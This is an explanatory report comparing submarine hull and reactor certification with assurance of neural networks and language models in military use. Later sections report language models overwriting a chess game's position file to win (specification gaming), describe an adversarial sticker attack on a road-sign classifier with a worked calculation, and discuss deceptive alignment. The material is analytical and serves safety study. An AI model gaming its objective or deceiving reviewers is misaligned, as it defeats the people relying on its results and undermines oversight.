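# Why submarine hull and reactor certification does not transfer directly to learned AI systems

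## What submarine certification promises, and what a learned system is

The United States Navy established its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in 1963. Under the programme, the Navy certifies that a submarine will keep seawater out and that the crew can return it to the surface if some gets in. The programme requires a verifiable record for every part that serves either purpose. A separate office oversees naval reactors under its own, equally strict rules.

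Armed forces now also have to judge learned systems, which nobody had to certify in 1963. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, not from rules that engineers wrote. Here the term means a neural network. An admiral deciding whether to rely on one would want something as solid as a SUBSAFE certificate. Whether such a certificate could mean anything for a network depends on what the submarine certificate is based on.

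### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, a nuclear attack submarine and the first of its class, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off New England. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave a congressional committee the Navy's account of what probably happened. A silver-brazed pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. The shipyard had checked only a small sample of these joints. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the propulsion it would normally have used to drive itself upwards. The remaining way to surface was to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze in the piping and restricted the flow, and Thresher kept sinking. Investigators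 later saw the same icing in a pierside test on its sister boat, USS Tinosa, according to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis of the court testimony.

This account is a reconstruction, and parts of it are still disputed. The Court of Inquiry thought a piping failure in a saltwater system was the most probable cause, as *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) notes, but it could not settle the matter. No later evidence has settled it either, according to *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (U.S. Navy, 2020). *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) reports an objection from acoustic experts that a leak at that pressure would have been very loud, and that the recordings of the sinking contain no such noise. The Naval Institute's analysis gives most weight to a broader problem, that the Navy had nearly doubled the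 depth at which its submarines operated without tightening specifications, inspection and procedures fast enough to match.

The Navy had found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, and it set about correcting all of them without waiting to learn which had sunk the boat. It created SUBSAFE for this purpose in June 1963 and issued the certification criterion that December. In 1974, after thirty-seven changes, it codified the requirements in a manual that still governs the programme in revised form.

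### What the Navy certifies

Sullivan names four areas of certification: design, material, fabrication and testing. For a valve on a pipe that brings in seawater for cooling, certifying the design means that engineers have shown, by drawing and calculation, that a valve of this shape can hold against the pressure at depth. Certifying the material means confirming that the metal is the alloy on the drawing, and certifying the fabrication means confirming that qualified people made and installed the valve by the approved procedure. Testing means that somebody has put the finished system under pressure and it held. In each area the Navy wants objective quality evidence, roughly a record that another person can verify. A certifying official reviews the collected package before the boat's sea trials, and a second review follows before the boat may operate without restriction. The Navy must then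 maintain the certification for as long as the boat serves.

Submarine certification officially promises "maximum reasonable assurance" of watertight integrity and of the ability to recover from flooding, a phrase still used in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026). This assurance is less than a guarantee, and it is not a probability. Rear Admiral Todd Weeks did use the word "guarantee" at a memorial service, but he applied it to compliance with a standard, saying that to certify "means to guarantee as meeting a standard" (Naval Sea Systems Command [NAVSEA], 2025).

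A submarine's certificate combines two claims. The first is that the boat meets the standard, which its records are meant to establish. The second is that a boat that meets the standard will keep water out or be able to surface if it floods. Records of work on one boat cannot establish the second claim, which rests on metallurgy, naval architecture and what the Navy learned from the boats it lost.

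The promise is also deliberately narrow. Sullivan told the committee that the programme focuses only on flooding and recovery, and that even the success of the boat's mission is a side benefit. *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019) quotes him in retirement describing the scope as "Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it," which leaves out electrical hazards and shipboard fires.

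SUBSAFE certification also leaves out the reactor. NASA (2002), which studied the Navy's methods for lessons for human space flight, matched each hazard aboard a submarine to the office that manages it. For flooding, one part of NAVSEA sets the technical requirements and another verifies that the boat complies, but for the reactor, Naval Reactors, a joint body of the Navy and the Department of Energy, does both. Its responsibility runs from research and design through operation to disposal of the plant, and Naval Reactors (2025) adds the selection and training of the people who run it. The 1982 executive order setting out this arrangement remains in force under the U.S. Code. Anyone who proposes to certify AI "the way the Navy certifies submarines" therefore has at least two different methods to choose from.

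### The safety record, and how far it can be trusted

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. When he testified in 2003, it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified boat. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Weeks made the same claim in April 2025, and Demo (2026), in *We Will Never Forget*, credited the programme with more than sixty years without a similar event. Submarines still have accidents. AP's *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback* relays a letter from two members of Congress who say that USS South Dakota ran into something on the seabed, but they do not report the loss of the boat.

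At one loss every three years, the Navy would have expected about twenty more between 1963 and 2025. If losses arrive at random at a steady rate, the odds of seeing one or none are far below one in a million, so luck alone does not explain the record. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the programme, because a great deal else changed and there is no control group of similar boats that went to sea over the same decades without it.

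Cox's list for 1915 to 1963 includes five submarines that sank after accidental collisions with other vessels and five that the Navy lost after they ran aground, four of those in wartime. Sound pipe joints would have saved few of them. An electrical fire and battery explosions destroyed USS Cochino in 1949, and SUBSAFE does not cover fires. Going by Cox's descriptions, perhaps five boats sank in a way that the programme directly addresses: F-4 in 1915, after a battery acid leak compromised her hull; S-5 in 1920 and Squalus in 1939, which both flooded through the main air intake; O-9 in 1941, on a deep test dive; and Thresher. At a rate of five in 48 years, we would expect six or seven more such losses by 2025. The chance of seeing none would be roughly one in six hundred, which is still surprising but a much weaker contrast than sixteen against zero. The count is also uncertain. Cox warns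 that the total depends on what one calls a loss, and Squalus was raised and fought in the Second World War under another name.

Alongside SUBSAFE, the Navy changed its operating practices and crew training after Thresher. It also approved for general use a procedure that draws a few minutes of propulsion from the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran Naval Reactors, acknowledged to the court that this heat could make enough steam to bring a submarine to the surface. The procedure addressed the same chain of events as SUBSAFE but was not part of that program.

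A clean record also doesn't show that the programme was healthy throughout. Sullivan said reviewers in the 1980s found complacency and a habit of treating standards as goals. No certified boat sank in those years either. SUBSAFE most likely prevented some losses, but nobody can say how many. It is also hard to copy, because nobody can tell from the record which parts of the programme prevented them.

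### What a neural network is

SUBSAFE has incorporated new technology before, including computers. Sullivan's example was fly-by-wire control on the Seawolf and Virginia classes, in which electronics carry the helmsman's orders to the control surfaces. In conventional control software, an engineer writes each rule and a second engineer can read it and compare it with the requirement, but a neural network has no written rules to read in this way.

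A network is a long calculation that takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels the input is 921,600 numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. The basic unit of the calculation multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a number called a weight, *w*, and adds up the results together with a constant, *b*. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero if it is not:

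output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Each layer contains many such units and feeds the next layer, and the last one produces a score for every label on a list. A standard formula then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A photograph might get 0.91 for "fishing vessel", 0.06 for "patrol craft" and small remainders for everything else. Nothing in the arithmetic ensures that the network is right 91 times in a hundred when it puts out 0.91, even though these numbers look like probabilities.

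The weights start as random numbers, so at first the answers are worthless. Training is the process that improves them. Engineers supply a large set of photographs with the correct labels attached. For each photograph a program computes an error, *L*, usually the negative logarithm of the number that the network gave to the correct label. The error is close to zero when that number is close to one, and it grows without limit as the number approaches zero. Calculus then shows, for every weight in the network, which direction of change would reduce the error, and the program moves the weight a little that way:

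*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this many times, typically until the error stops falling on a set of photographs it has not trained on.

The engineers choose the examples, the arrangement of the layers, the measure of error and when to stop training, but they do not write a rule that a vessel with nets over the stern is a fishing vessel. Training may produce weights that identify fishing vessels by their nets, or it may produce weights that respond to the harbour in the background, if most of the fishing vessels in the examples were photographed in harbour. Both sets of weights could score well on those photographs, and the difference would appear only when the system classified vessels at sea.

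Networks are opaque in the sense that their weights are hard to interpret. An inspector can copy every weight exactly, which no one can do for the inside of a weld, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Researchers can work out what some groups of weights do, but they cannot yet turn a large network into a list of rules that an inspector could check against a specification.

### Two examples

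This report uses two hypothetical systems as examples. The first is a network that labels vessels in camera images from an unmanned boat. It works as described above, choosing from a fixed list of labels, and a person could in principle establish the right label for each image. Other software on the boat uses the label, perhaps to decide how much room to give the other vessel or whether to alert an operator ashore. If the network labels a trawler as a patrol craft, that software acts on the wrong label, possibly before anyone has looked at the image.

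The other is a general-purpose language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, which a headquarters staff uses in military planning. Its input is text, cut into short fragments and turned into numbers. Its output is a probability for every fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers fit the weights to a very large body of writing, by the same method of small corrections, and then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Officers might ask it to summarise reports, compare supply routes or draft a plan. It has no fixed list of outputs, and two competent officers may disagree about which of its plans is better. It can also produce a fluent sentence that gives the wrong load limit for a bridge, and any harm that follows will usually happen because someone read the sentence and believed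 it.

Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so a submarine hull that holds at its test depth gives its builders good reason to expect that it will hold at half that depth. They still cannot be certain, because hulls and pipes wear, and Thresher had been to test depth more than forty times before it was lost. No comparable law connects a neural network's answers in clear noon light with its answers in fog. But certification also relies on signed work records and on inspectors who do not answer to the programme manager. Neither depends on a law of nature, and the Navy could require both for a neural network tomorrow. SUBSAFE has always used the two kinds of support together, so its safety record does not show how much each contributed. That leaves the question of which parts of certification depend on physics and which on organisation.

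## Writing the requirement and drawing the boundary

Before anyone can certify a part, somebody has to decide that it needs certifying and write down what it must do. SUBSAFE makes that decision easier by covering only two functions, keeping the sea out and recovering from a flood. An engineer can ask of any item aboard whether water would come in if it failed, or whether the crew would need it to stop the flooding and surface. By that test, a valve on a cooling-water pipe belongs on the list and the galley oven does not.

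The items on the list make up the certification boundary, which Sullivan defines as the structures, systems and components critical to watertight integrity and recovery. The boundary can run through a single system, so the strict rules cover one stretch of piping and not the next. The SUBSAFE manual defines the boundary, and boundary books show it in diagrams. Designers also produce mapping drawings. *Submarine Safety Material Certification Composite Lists*, a Navy document on contract paperwork, pairs these drawings with lists that give the Navy's auditors positive evidence about the work that certification requires. The Navy must keep the books and drawings current for as long as the boat is in service.

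People chose this boundary and can move it. Sullivan says the Navy redefined it after submarines became better at recovering from flooding and the Navy had set up a disciplined way to identify and control material. A steering group of admirals and senior civilians defines the programme's scope.

The SUBSAFE boundary includes nothing for the sake of the mission. A certified submarine could fail to find a single target and still satisfy every SUBSAFE requirement. Developers of a neural network usually start with mission performance and first quote the network's accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. This figure counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

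### Requirements that someone can measure

Many requirements inside the boundary specify something an inspector can check, such as an alloy, a dimension or a pressure that a system must hold. NASA's team found that the Navy's safety requirements were clearly documented, achievable, and seldom waived or tailored.

Because a written standard defined a sound pipe joint, it was possible to estimate how many of Thresher's were bad. The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. According to Sullivan, inspectors examined 145 of them with ultrasound during its last shipyard period, and 14 per cent fell below standard. The same proportion across the whole boat would mean more than 400 bad joints. But a measurable requirement is little use if the schedule takes priority over it. The yard was to inspect only as far as it could without delaying the ship, and Thresher sailed.

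### What nobody can write down for a network

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two engineers who have long worked on safety-critical computer systems, distinguish requirements from specifications. A requirement describes the effect a system should have on the world around it, such as an autopilot keeping the aircraft within a certain band of altitude. A specification describes how the system will achieve that effect.

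Engineers can write a requirement for the vessel classifier, such as "Of the warships that pass within three kilometres in daylight, label at least 95 in 100 as warships." This requirement is a rate, whereas a brazed joint passes or fails, but a test could still show that the classifier falls short. The specification is harder to write, because it would have to state when an array of 921,600 numbers shows a warship.

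The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the external marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and carries a crew under military discipline. A camera image may show the marks, but it cannot show whether the officer in command holds a commission.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the Naval Air Warfare Development Center, describes two ways to specify ordinary software. One is to give the correct output for every input, and the other is to state the rules the program must follow. If each number in the photograph can take 256 values, the row count of a complete table of inputs would have more than two million digits. Nobody knows how to write the rules either. So engineers supply a few thousand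 rows as labelled photographs, and training fills in the rest.

The choice of photographs and of training objective therefore takes the place of a specification, and Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone is then supposed to verify the system against. A reviewer who wants to know whether an armed coastguard cutter counts as a warship can only consult the labels, and two labellers may have marked cutters differently. The Navy could resolve such disagreements with a written labelling guide, which engineers would review as they review a drawing. The guide would settle the right answers for the photographs in the set, but engineers could not use it to predict how the network will treat a cutter unlike those.

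### Where the behaviour and the intention part

A network can do the wrong thing because the requirement is incomplete. If the requirement covers missed warships but not trawlers mistaken for warships, a network that labels every vessel a warship will satisfy it perfectly. This problem is older than machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check the finished system against its safety requirements. They blame requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The designers had not dealt with the possibility that a single sensor would fail. Someone who knows aircraft, or the sea, has to notice such an omission, because better training would not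 fix it.

Even with a complete requirement, the training objective may differ from it. Take 1,000 photographs of which ten show warships, and reduce the labels to "warship" and "other". A network that ignored the picture and always gave "other" a score of 0.99 would have an average error of

−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056

on the measure described earlier, against 0.69 for a network that always gave even odds. It would label 990 photographs correctly and miss every warship. Real training would normally do better than this, but the example shows how low the error can go while the system is useless for its purpose.

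Engineers can narrow the difference by stating how bad each mistake is. Let a false alarm be a loss of 1 and a missed warship a loss of *c*, and let *p* be the true probability that the vessel is a warship. The average loss is then 1 − *p* from raising an alert and *cp* from staying silent, so the boat should raise an alert whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If a missed warship is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the boat should raise an alert whenever the probability is above one in a hundred. The formula requires the true probability, which may differ from the network's score. An officer also has to choose *c*, because it depends on what the boat is for.

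Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. Suppose developers let the classifier answer "unknown" and score it only on the images it labels. Training can then raise the score by making the classifier answer "unknown" for every difficult vessel. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which language models were told to win against a strong chess engine and given access to the computer that ran the game. Without any suggestion to do so, some models overwrote the file that recorded the position, which left the engine with a lost game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such things only after the experimenters told them that normal play would not work.

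The instruction was to win, and the models that changed the file did win in the literal sense. An officer creates the same kind of opening by asking a planning model for a supply plan that meets every limit in a spreadsheet and letting it edit the spreadsheet. Gaming exploits a flaw in the objective, so in a sense it is not a separate problem. But a flaw that would be harmless in an unused document can do great harm once a powerful system searches for high scores under that objective. Nobody can detect this from the score alone, because gaming also produces a high score, so somebody has to examine how the system achieved it.

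### Stating the conditions of use

If engineers cannot specify a system's behaviour everywhere, they can at least limit where they rely on it. An operating domain states the conditions under which a system is meant to work and its evidence holds. A submarine's operating domain includes a depth limit, which the crew can obey by reading a gauge. Sullivan told Congress that immediately after the Navy lost Thresher, it restricted the depth of all its submarines until it could understand what had happened.

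Such limits are attractive because they can make a poorly understood interior matter less. Bloomfield and Rushby point to nuclear plants, where a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow are enough to keep the reactor within safe limits, without detailed sensing inside the core. Developers of self-driving cars use the same idea. For the vessel classifier, a domain might look like this, with limits invented for the purpose:

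| Condition | Stated limit | Can the boat check it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | Waves up to 2.5 metres | Roughly, from its own motion |
| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Yes, from a clock and its position, though these will not detect fog or glare |
| Range | 200 metres to 3 kilometres | Yes with radar, but radar gives the boat away; a single camera is a poor substitute |
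| Vessel type | The 40 types in the training photographs | Not reliably |

The last row, on vessel types, is the difficult one. To check whether a vessel is one of the 40 types, the boat has to identify it, which is the task it gave the network. A second network could look for unfamiliar vessels, but then somebody would have to certify that network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the general problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*: a safeguard that has to perceive the world often needs machine learning to do it. A conventional run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks the network and can override it, could enforce the rows on waves and sun but could do little about the row on vessel types.

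The conditions in that row are also the easiest for an enemy to manipulate. A navy can repaint a patrol craft or hang nets over its stern, but it can't change the sun's position.

Conditions also combine. Four bands of sea state, four of light and five of range, with 40 vessel types, make 3,200 combinations, so 10,000 test photographs spread evenly would give about three to each. The list of conditions may also leave out something that matters, such as salt on the lens. Engineers have no theory that predicts which properties of a photograph will cause a network to make errors, so they learn the list partly from failures. An operating domain is therefore a much weaker limit than the one on a depth gauge, but it is still worth having because it rules out many situations in which nobody has any evidence.

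### What is the system?

The planning model has no fixed task to draw a boundary around, and its developers did not build it for any one of the jobs a headquarters gives it. A domain such as "staff documents in English" excludes very little. Bloomfield and Rushby call such models foundation models, meaning general models that other people build into many applications. They argue that the difficulty with most learned systems is specifying and verifying their behaviour. The developers of a foundation model face an earlier problem, because they usually do not know the environment it will work in. They therefore cannot list the hazards or write the safety requirements, so whoever builds the application has to do both.

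Bloomfield and Rushby ask "What is the system?" and answer that a mechanism can't be called safe apart from its surroundings, because that is where the harm happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. Developers are still expected to write good software, just as a foundry is expected to supply good metal, but good metal alone doesn't make a wing safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion of AI assurance is about the quality of the component rather than the safety of the system that uses it.

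So the headquarters could draw its boundary around the planning process rather than the model. The system would then consist of the model, the bridge database, the form on which a route reaches a transport unit, and the officer who signs it. One requirement might be that no route goes out until an engineer officer has compared every bridge's load limit with the survey record. An auditor can check whether this happened without anyone having to define a good plan.

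A boundary this wide includes people, who have their own weaknesses. Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective, because they come to depend on the automation, tire of watching it and lose the skill to do without it. The requirement therefore has to cover the officer's training and the time available for the check. People will also find new uses for the tool. A headquarters that approved the model for comparing routes may find within a month that someone is using it to estimate enemy strength, and the certificate should not cover that use.

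### The case for certifying less

SUBSAFE seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the programme's narrow purpose makes it more acceptable and practical, since the extra rigour applies only to the work that lets a submarine surface and return to port. Certifying everything about a submarine to that standard would probably cost too much to sustain. On this view, an armed force should pick a few functions that must not fail and certify those, rather than try to certify "the AI" as a whole.

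This works very well for some functions. Suppose the unmanned boat must keep at least 500 metres from every other vessel, whatever its label. Radar measures the distance and conventional software steers. The classifier can then mislabel every trawler without affecting that function, so it sits outside the boundary, as a submarine's galley oven does. It must stay outside, and it would move inside if a later version of the software let the boat pass closer to anything labelled "fishing vessel".

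Safety and mission functions cannot always be separated so cleanly. A submarine can surface whether or not its torpedoes work. But if a commander may fire based on a network's label, distinguishing a fishing vessel from a warship is both the mission and the safety function, and the network performs it. The armed force can either require another source of identification before anyone fires or accept that the certificate will not cover misidentification, the failure people worry about most.

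A narrow certificate also leaves out hazards that someone else must manage. Leveson thinks USS Scorpion most likely sank because one of its own torpedoes exploded in the torpedo room. The boat had missed its SUBSAFE inspections, but SUBSAFE does not cover weapons, and Sullivan told Congress that the programme would not have prevented the loss. The Navy can keep the certificate narrow because it has other programmes for weapons, fire and reactors. An armed force that certified three functions of a planning tool and had no programme for the rest would encourage its officers to treat the certificate as approval of the whole tool.

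Certifying even a few functions can mean examining many things. SUBSAFE covers only two functions, but its requirements extend to contracts, spare parts, the organisation of the work and the control of repairs, because keeping water out depends on all of them. The headquarters could likewise certify a single function, that no convoy order sends a vehicle over a bridge too weak to carry it, and then examine everything that function depends on. If the engineer officer checks each load limit against the original survey, a wrong figure from the model only delays the staff. But if the officer relies on the model's own summary of the survey, the model is inside the boundary, and somebody has to specify how often it may get a number wrong.

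## Listing the ways a system can fail

Once engineers know which parts are inside the boundary, they ask how each one could fail. A failure mode is one way a part can stop doing its job. With a good list of these, engineers know what to strengthen, what to test and where to fit a backup.

### How engineers make the list

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts. Engineers take each part in turn and write down how it could fail, what could cause that, what would happen next and what would prevent or limit the harm. For a valve on a pipe that brings in seawater, some of the entries might be:

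| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not close | Seized stem | Crew cannot stop a leak further along the pipe | Second valve |
| Leaks when closed | Worn seat | Slow flooding | Regular pressure test |
| Body cracks | Flaw in the casting | Seawater enters at full pressure | X-ray of the casting, then a pressure test |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes an extension of the method in which engineers also score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to get a rough order for dealing with the modes.

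A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers start from one event they want to prevent and trace it back to its causes. They join causes with AND where the event needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough. For a submarine, the event might be "the boat floods and cannot surface". In a very simple tree, that event requires a flood AND a loss of propulsion AND a failure to blow the ballast tanks.

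Suppose that a flood, a reactor shutdown and ice in the air system each have a chance of one in 100 on a deep dive, a figure invented for the example. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. But on Thresher, by the Navy's account, the flood led to the reactor shutdown. If a flood stops the reactor half the time, the chance of all three rises to one in 20,000. If the air system also ices up every time the crew tries to blow the tanks at depth, the chance is one in 200. The tree has the same branches in every case, and an engineer who assumed independence in the last one would underestimate the chance by a factor of 5,000.

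Engineers were slow to adopt such calculations. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that it discouraged the agency from doing more. NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry began to use probabilities after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

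A fault tree covers only the causes of the event at the top and, according to NASA's handbook, only those the analyst considers realistic, so it does not list every way a system can fail.

### Designing against a fixed list of accidents

Nuclear regulators also require a check that involves no probabilities. They fix a short list of severe but credible accidents, called design basis accidents, and the designer must show that the plant can withstand each one. A standard example is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that carries heat away from the reactor core escapes. The core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so without water the fuel can overheat and melt.

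As Touzet and colleagues explain, the designer must assume that a pipe breaks and that the worst single failure in the safety systems happens at the same time. The emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. The plant passes only if it stays within fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature.

The designer doesn't have to know why the pipe broke, because corrosion, a bad weld and an earthquake could all lead to the same calculation. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, the reasoning being that a plant that survives them should also cope with a milder accident.

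### A hull calculation

A submarine hull shows why this reasoning can work. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe a real boat. Treat the hull as a plain steel tube with a radius *R* of 5 metres and a wall thickness *t* of 5 centimetres. At a depth of 300 metres, the pressure of the seawater is

*p* = density × gravity × depth = 1,025 × 9.8 × 300 ≈ 3.0 MPa,

or about thirty times atmospheric pressure. The stress around the circumference of a thin tube is

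*σ* = *pR*/*t* = 3.0 × 5 / 0.05 = 300 MPa.

HY-80, a steel used in submarine hulls, starts to deform permanently at about 550 MPa. The stress at 300 metres is 300 MPa, a little over half that limit. Stress rises in proportion to depth, so it would reach the limit at about 550 metres.

For this failure mode, builders can infer from one successful dive to 300 metres that the hull will hold at every shallower depth. They don't have to test those infinitely many depths one by one.

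But a tube under outside pressure can also buckle. If it is long and has nothing to stiffen it, it buckles at a pressure of roughly

*p* = *Et*³ / [4(1 − *ν*²)*R*³],

where *E*, the stiffness of steel, is about 205,000 MPa and *ν*, which measures how much steel bulges sideways when something squeezes it, is about 0.3. The answer is 0.056 MPa, the pressure under less than six metres of water. A tube that looked safe to 550 metres would collapse almost as soon as it submerged. Real hulls have ring-shaped frames to prevent this. They must also resist fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, which depends on the number of dives as well as their depth.

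Leaving one failure mode off the list can make the answer wrong by a factor of nearly 100. Once buckling is on the list, the same reasoning applies to it. A hull that does not buckle at 300 metres will not buckle at 200, provided it has not deteriorated since.

### Networks have no test depth

The unmanned boat's vessel classifier has no known counterpart to depth. Suppose its software shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks. The input is then 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, which makes about 10^362,500 possible images.

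The main problem is that nobody knows how to rank images by difficulty so that a right answer on one guarantees right answers on all the easier ones. The number of possible images matters less, because most of them are meaningless speckle and a hull also faces an unlimited number of possible pressures.

Even two nearly identical images can get different answers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. The weighted sum in a single unit shows how this can happen. Let an attacker change every input by a small amount *ε*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the total in the same direction, and it rises by

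*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. If every input shifts by one brightness step, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 6. If the sum is the score for "fishing vessel" and the other scores stay the same, the odds of that label increase about 400-fold.

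Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.02. A tester who added random speckle to thousands of images could easily miss the weakness, but an attacker who knew the weights could calculate the right change directly. A full network has many layers, but it behaves in much the same way for small enough changes.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues used a road-sign classifier's weights to work out where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that the classifier would label it a speed limit sign. The classifier made this error in every still photograph from the laboratory test and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. A person could see the stickers but might have taken them for vandalism.

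The experiment was easier than an attack at sea, because the sign stood still and the researchers had the network's weights. But an enemy might get the weights by capturing a boat, and may not always need them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that some altered images can disrupt classifiers in general. They also point out that we want a network to perceive the world accurately, and resistance to small changes doesn't ensure this, because a network could give the same wrong answer to an image and to everything that resembles it.

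### When conditions change

Networks also fail without being attacked. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs engineers used to train or test a network and those it receives in use. Suppose the classifier identifies 97 per cent of vessels correctly in clear weather and 70 per cent in fog. If two in every 100 test images show fog, it will score about 96 per cent on the test. On a coast where 40 in every 100 images show fog, it will score only about 86 per cent, although the network has not changed.

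The engineers could have predicted this drop because they had measured performance in fog. They have no such figure for conditions that don't appear in their test images. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in real use is necessarily lower than the test results, because any data set is a limited picture of the world. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since the Navy might use the boat only in easy waters, but expecting a drop is safer than assuming the test score will hold.

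Testing only in the worst weather would not be enough, because a network that does well in fog may rely on the outlines of ships and then do badly when low sun leaves half of a ship in shadow.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often deal with an unreliable part by fitting two. If each of two valves jams once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both will jam together about once in 10,000 attempts. This calculation fails if one cause can jam both valves, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

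Two copies of a network with the same weights will give the same answer to the same image. The second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake by the network. A second camera may help a little, because it records the vessel from a different angle. If 50 boats carry the same network, a paint scheme that causes an error on one boat may cause the same error on all of them.

Hardware failures can also have a common cause. Thresher's sister boat Tinosa had the same icing in its air system, so a second boat of the same kind would have been a poor backup.

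Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a group of different networks is generally more reliable than any one of them, but they see no feasible way to establish that the networks fail independently. Some scenes may be hard for all of them. Their example is an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene.

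Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. If two networks each make an error with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two failures each have a probability *p* of one in 100 and are uncorrelated, the probability that both occur is one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about one in 330.

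Language models seem to share many of their errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

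Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even so, a headquarters that asks one model to check another's figures for bridge limits can't multiply their error rates to get the chance that both are wrong.

### Why a fixed list may not work for advanced AI

Touzet and colleagues argue that a fixed list of design basis accidents is unworkable for advanced AI. People can use a general-purpose model in countless settings, and it may have abilities its developers did not expect. Since nobody understands these models well, any list of credible accidents would be incomplete and keep changing. A model may also get around even a well-defined safety limit through specification gaming. Nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system, and it is hard to know which measurements would warn of them.

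These arguments are much stronger for the planning model than for the vessel classifier. The classifier can only choose a label, so it can't change the rules that govern the boat. The planning model may get tasks that its developers never considered, and tools that let it edit files would give it room for specification gaming. A cracked pipe can be dangerous, but its behavior doesn't depend on how an engineer worded the safety requirement.

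Narrowing a system's job shortens the list of ways it can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical advice tool, which doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons.

Engineers can also adapt existing methods such as HAZOP, in which they use guidewords to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie" and "is biased". They also recommend considering how an incompetent or malicious person might behave in the same job. They think Microsoft should have anticipated that users would teach its Twitter chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, as they did in less than a day. A headquarters could ask what damage a careless or disloyal staff officer could do with the access it plans to give the model.

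The resulting list would be useful, but many of its entries would be less informative than those for a valve. Touzet and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They suggest that training may cause this by rewarding outputs that trick human reviewers, and they rate the chance of detecting it as extremely low. An engineer who lists "valve body cracks" can specify a pressure at which to test the valve, but no comparable standard test exists for deceptive alignment.

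### Physical lists are incomplete too

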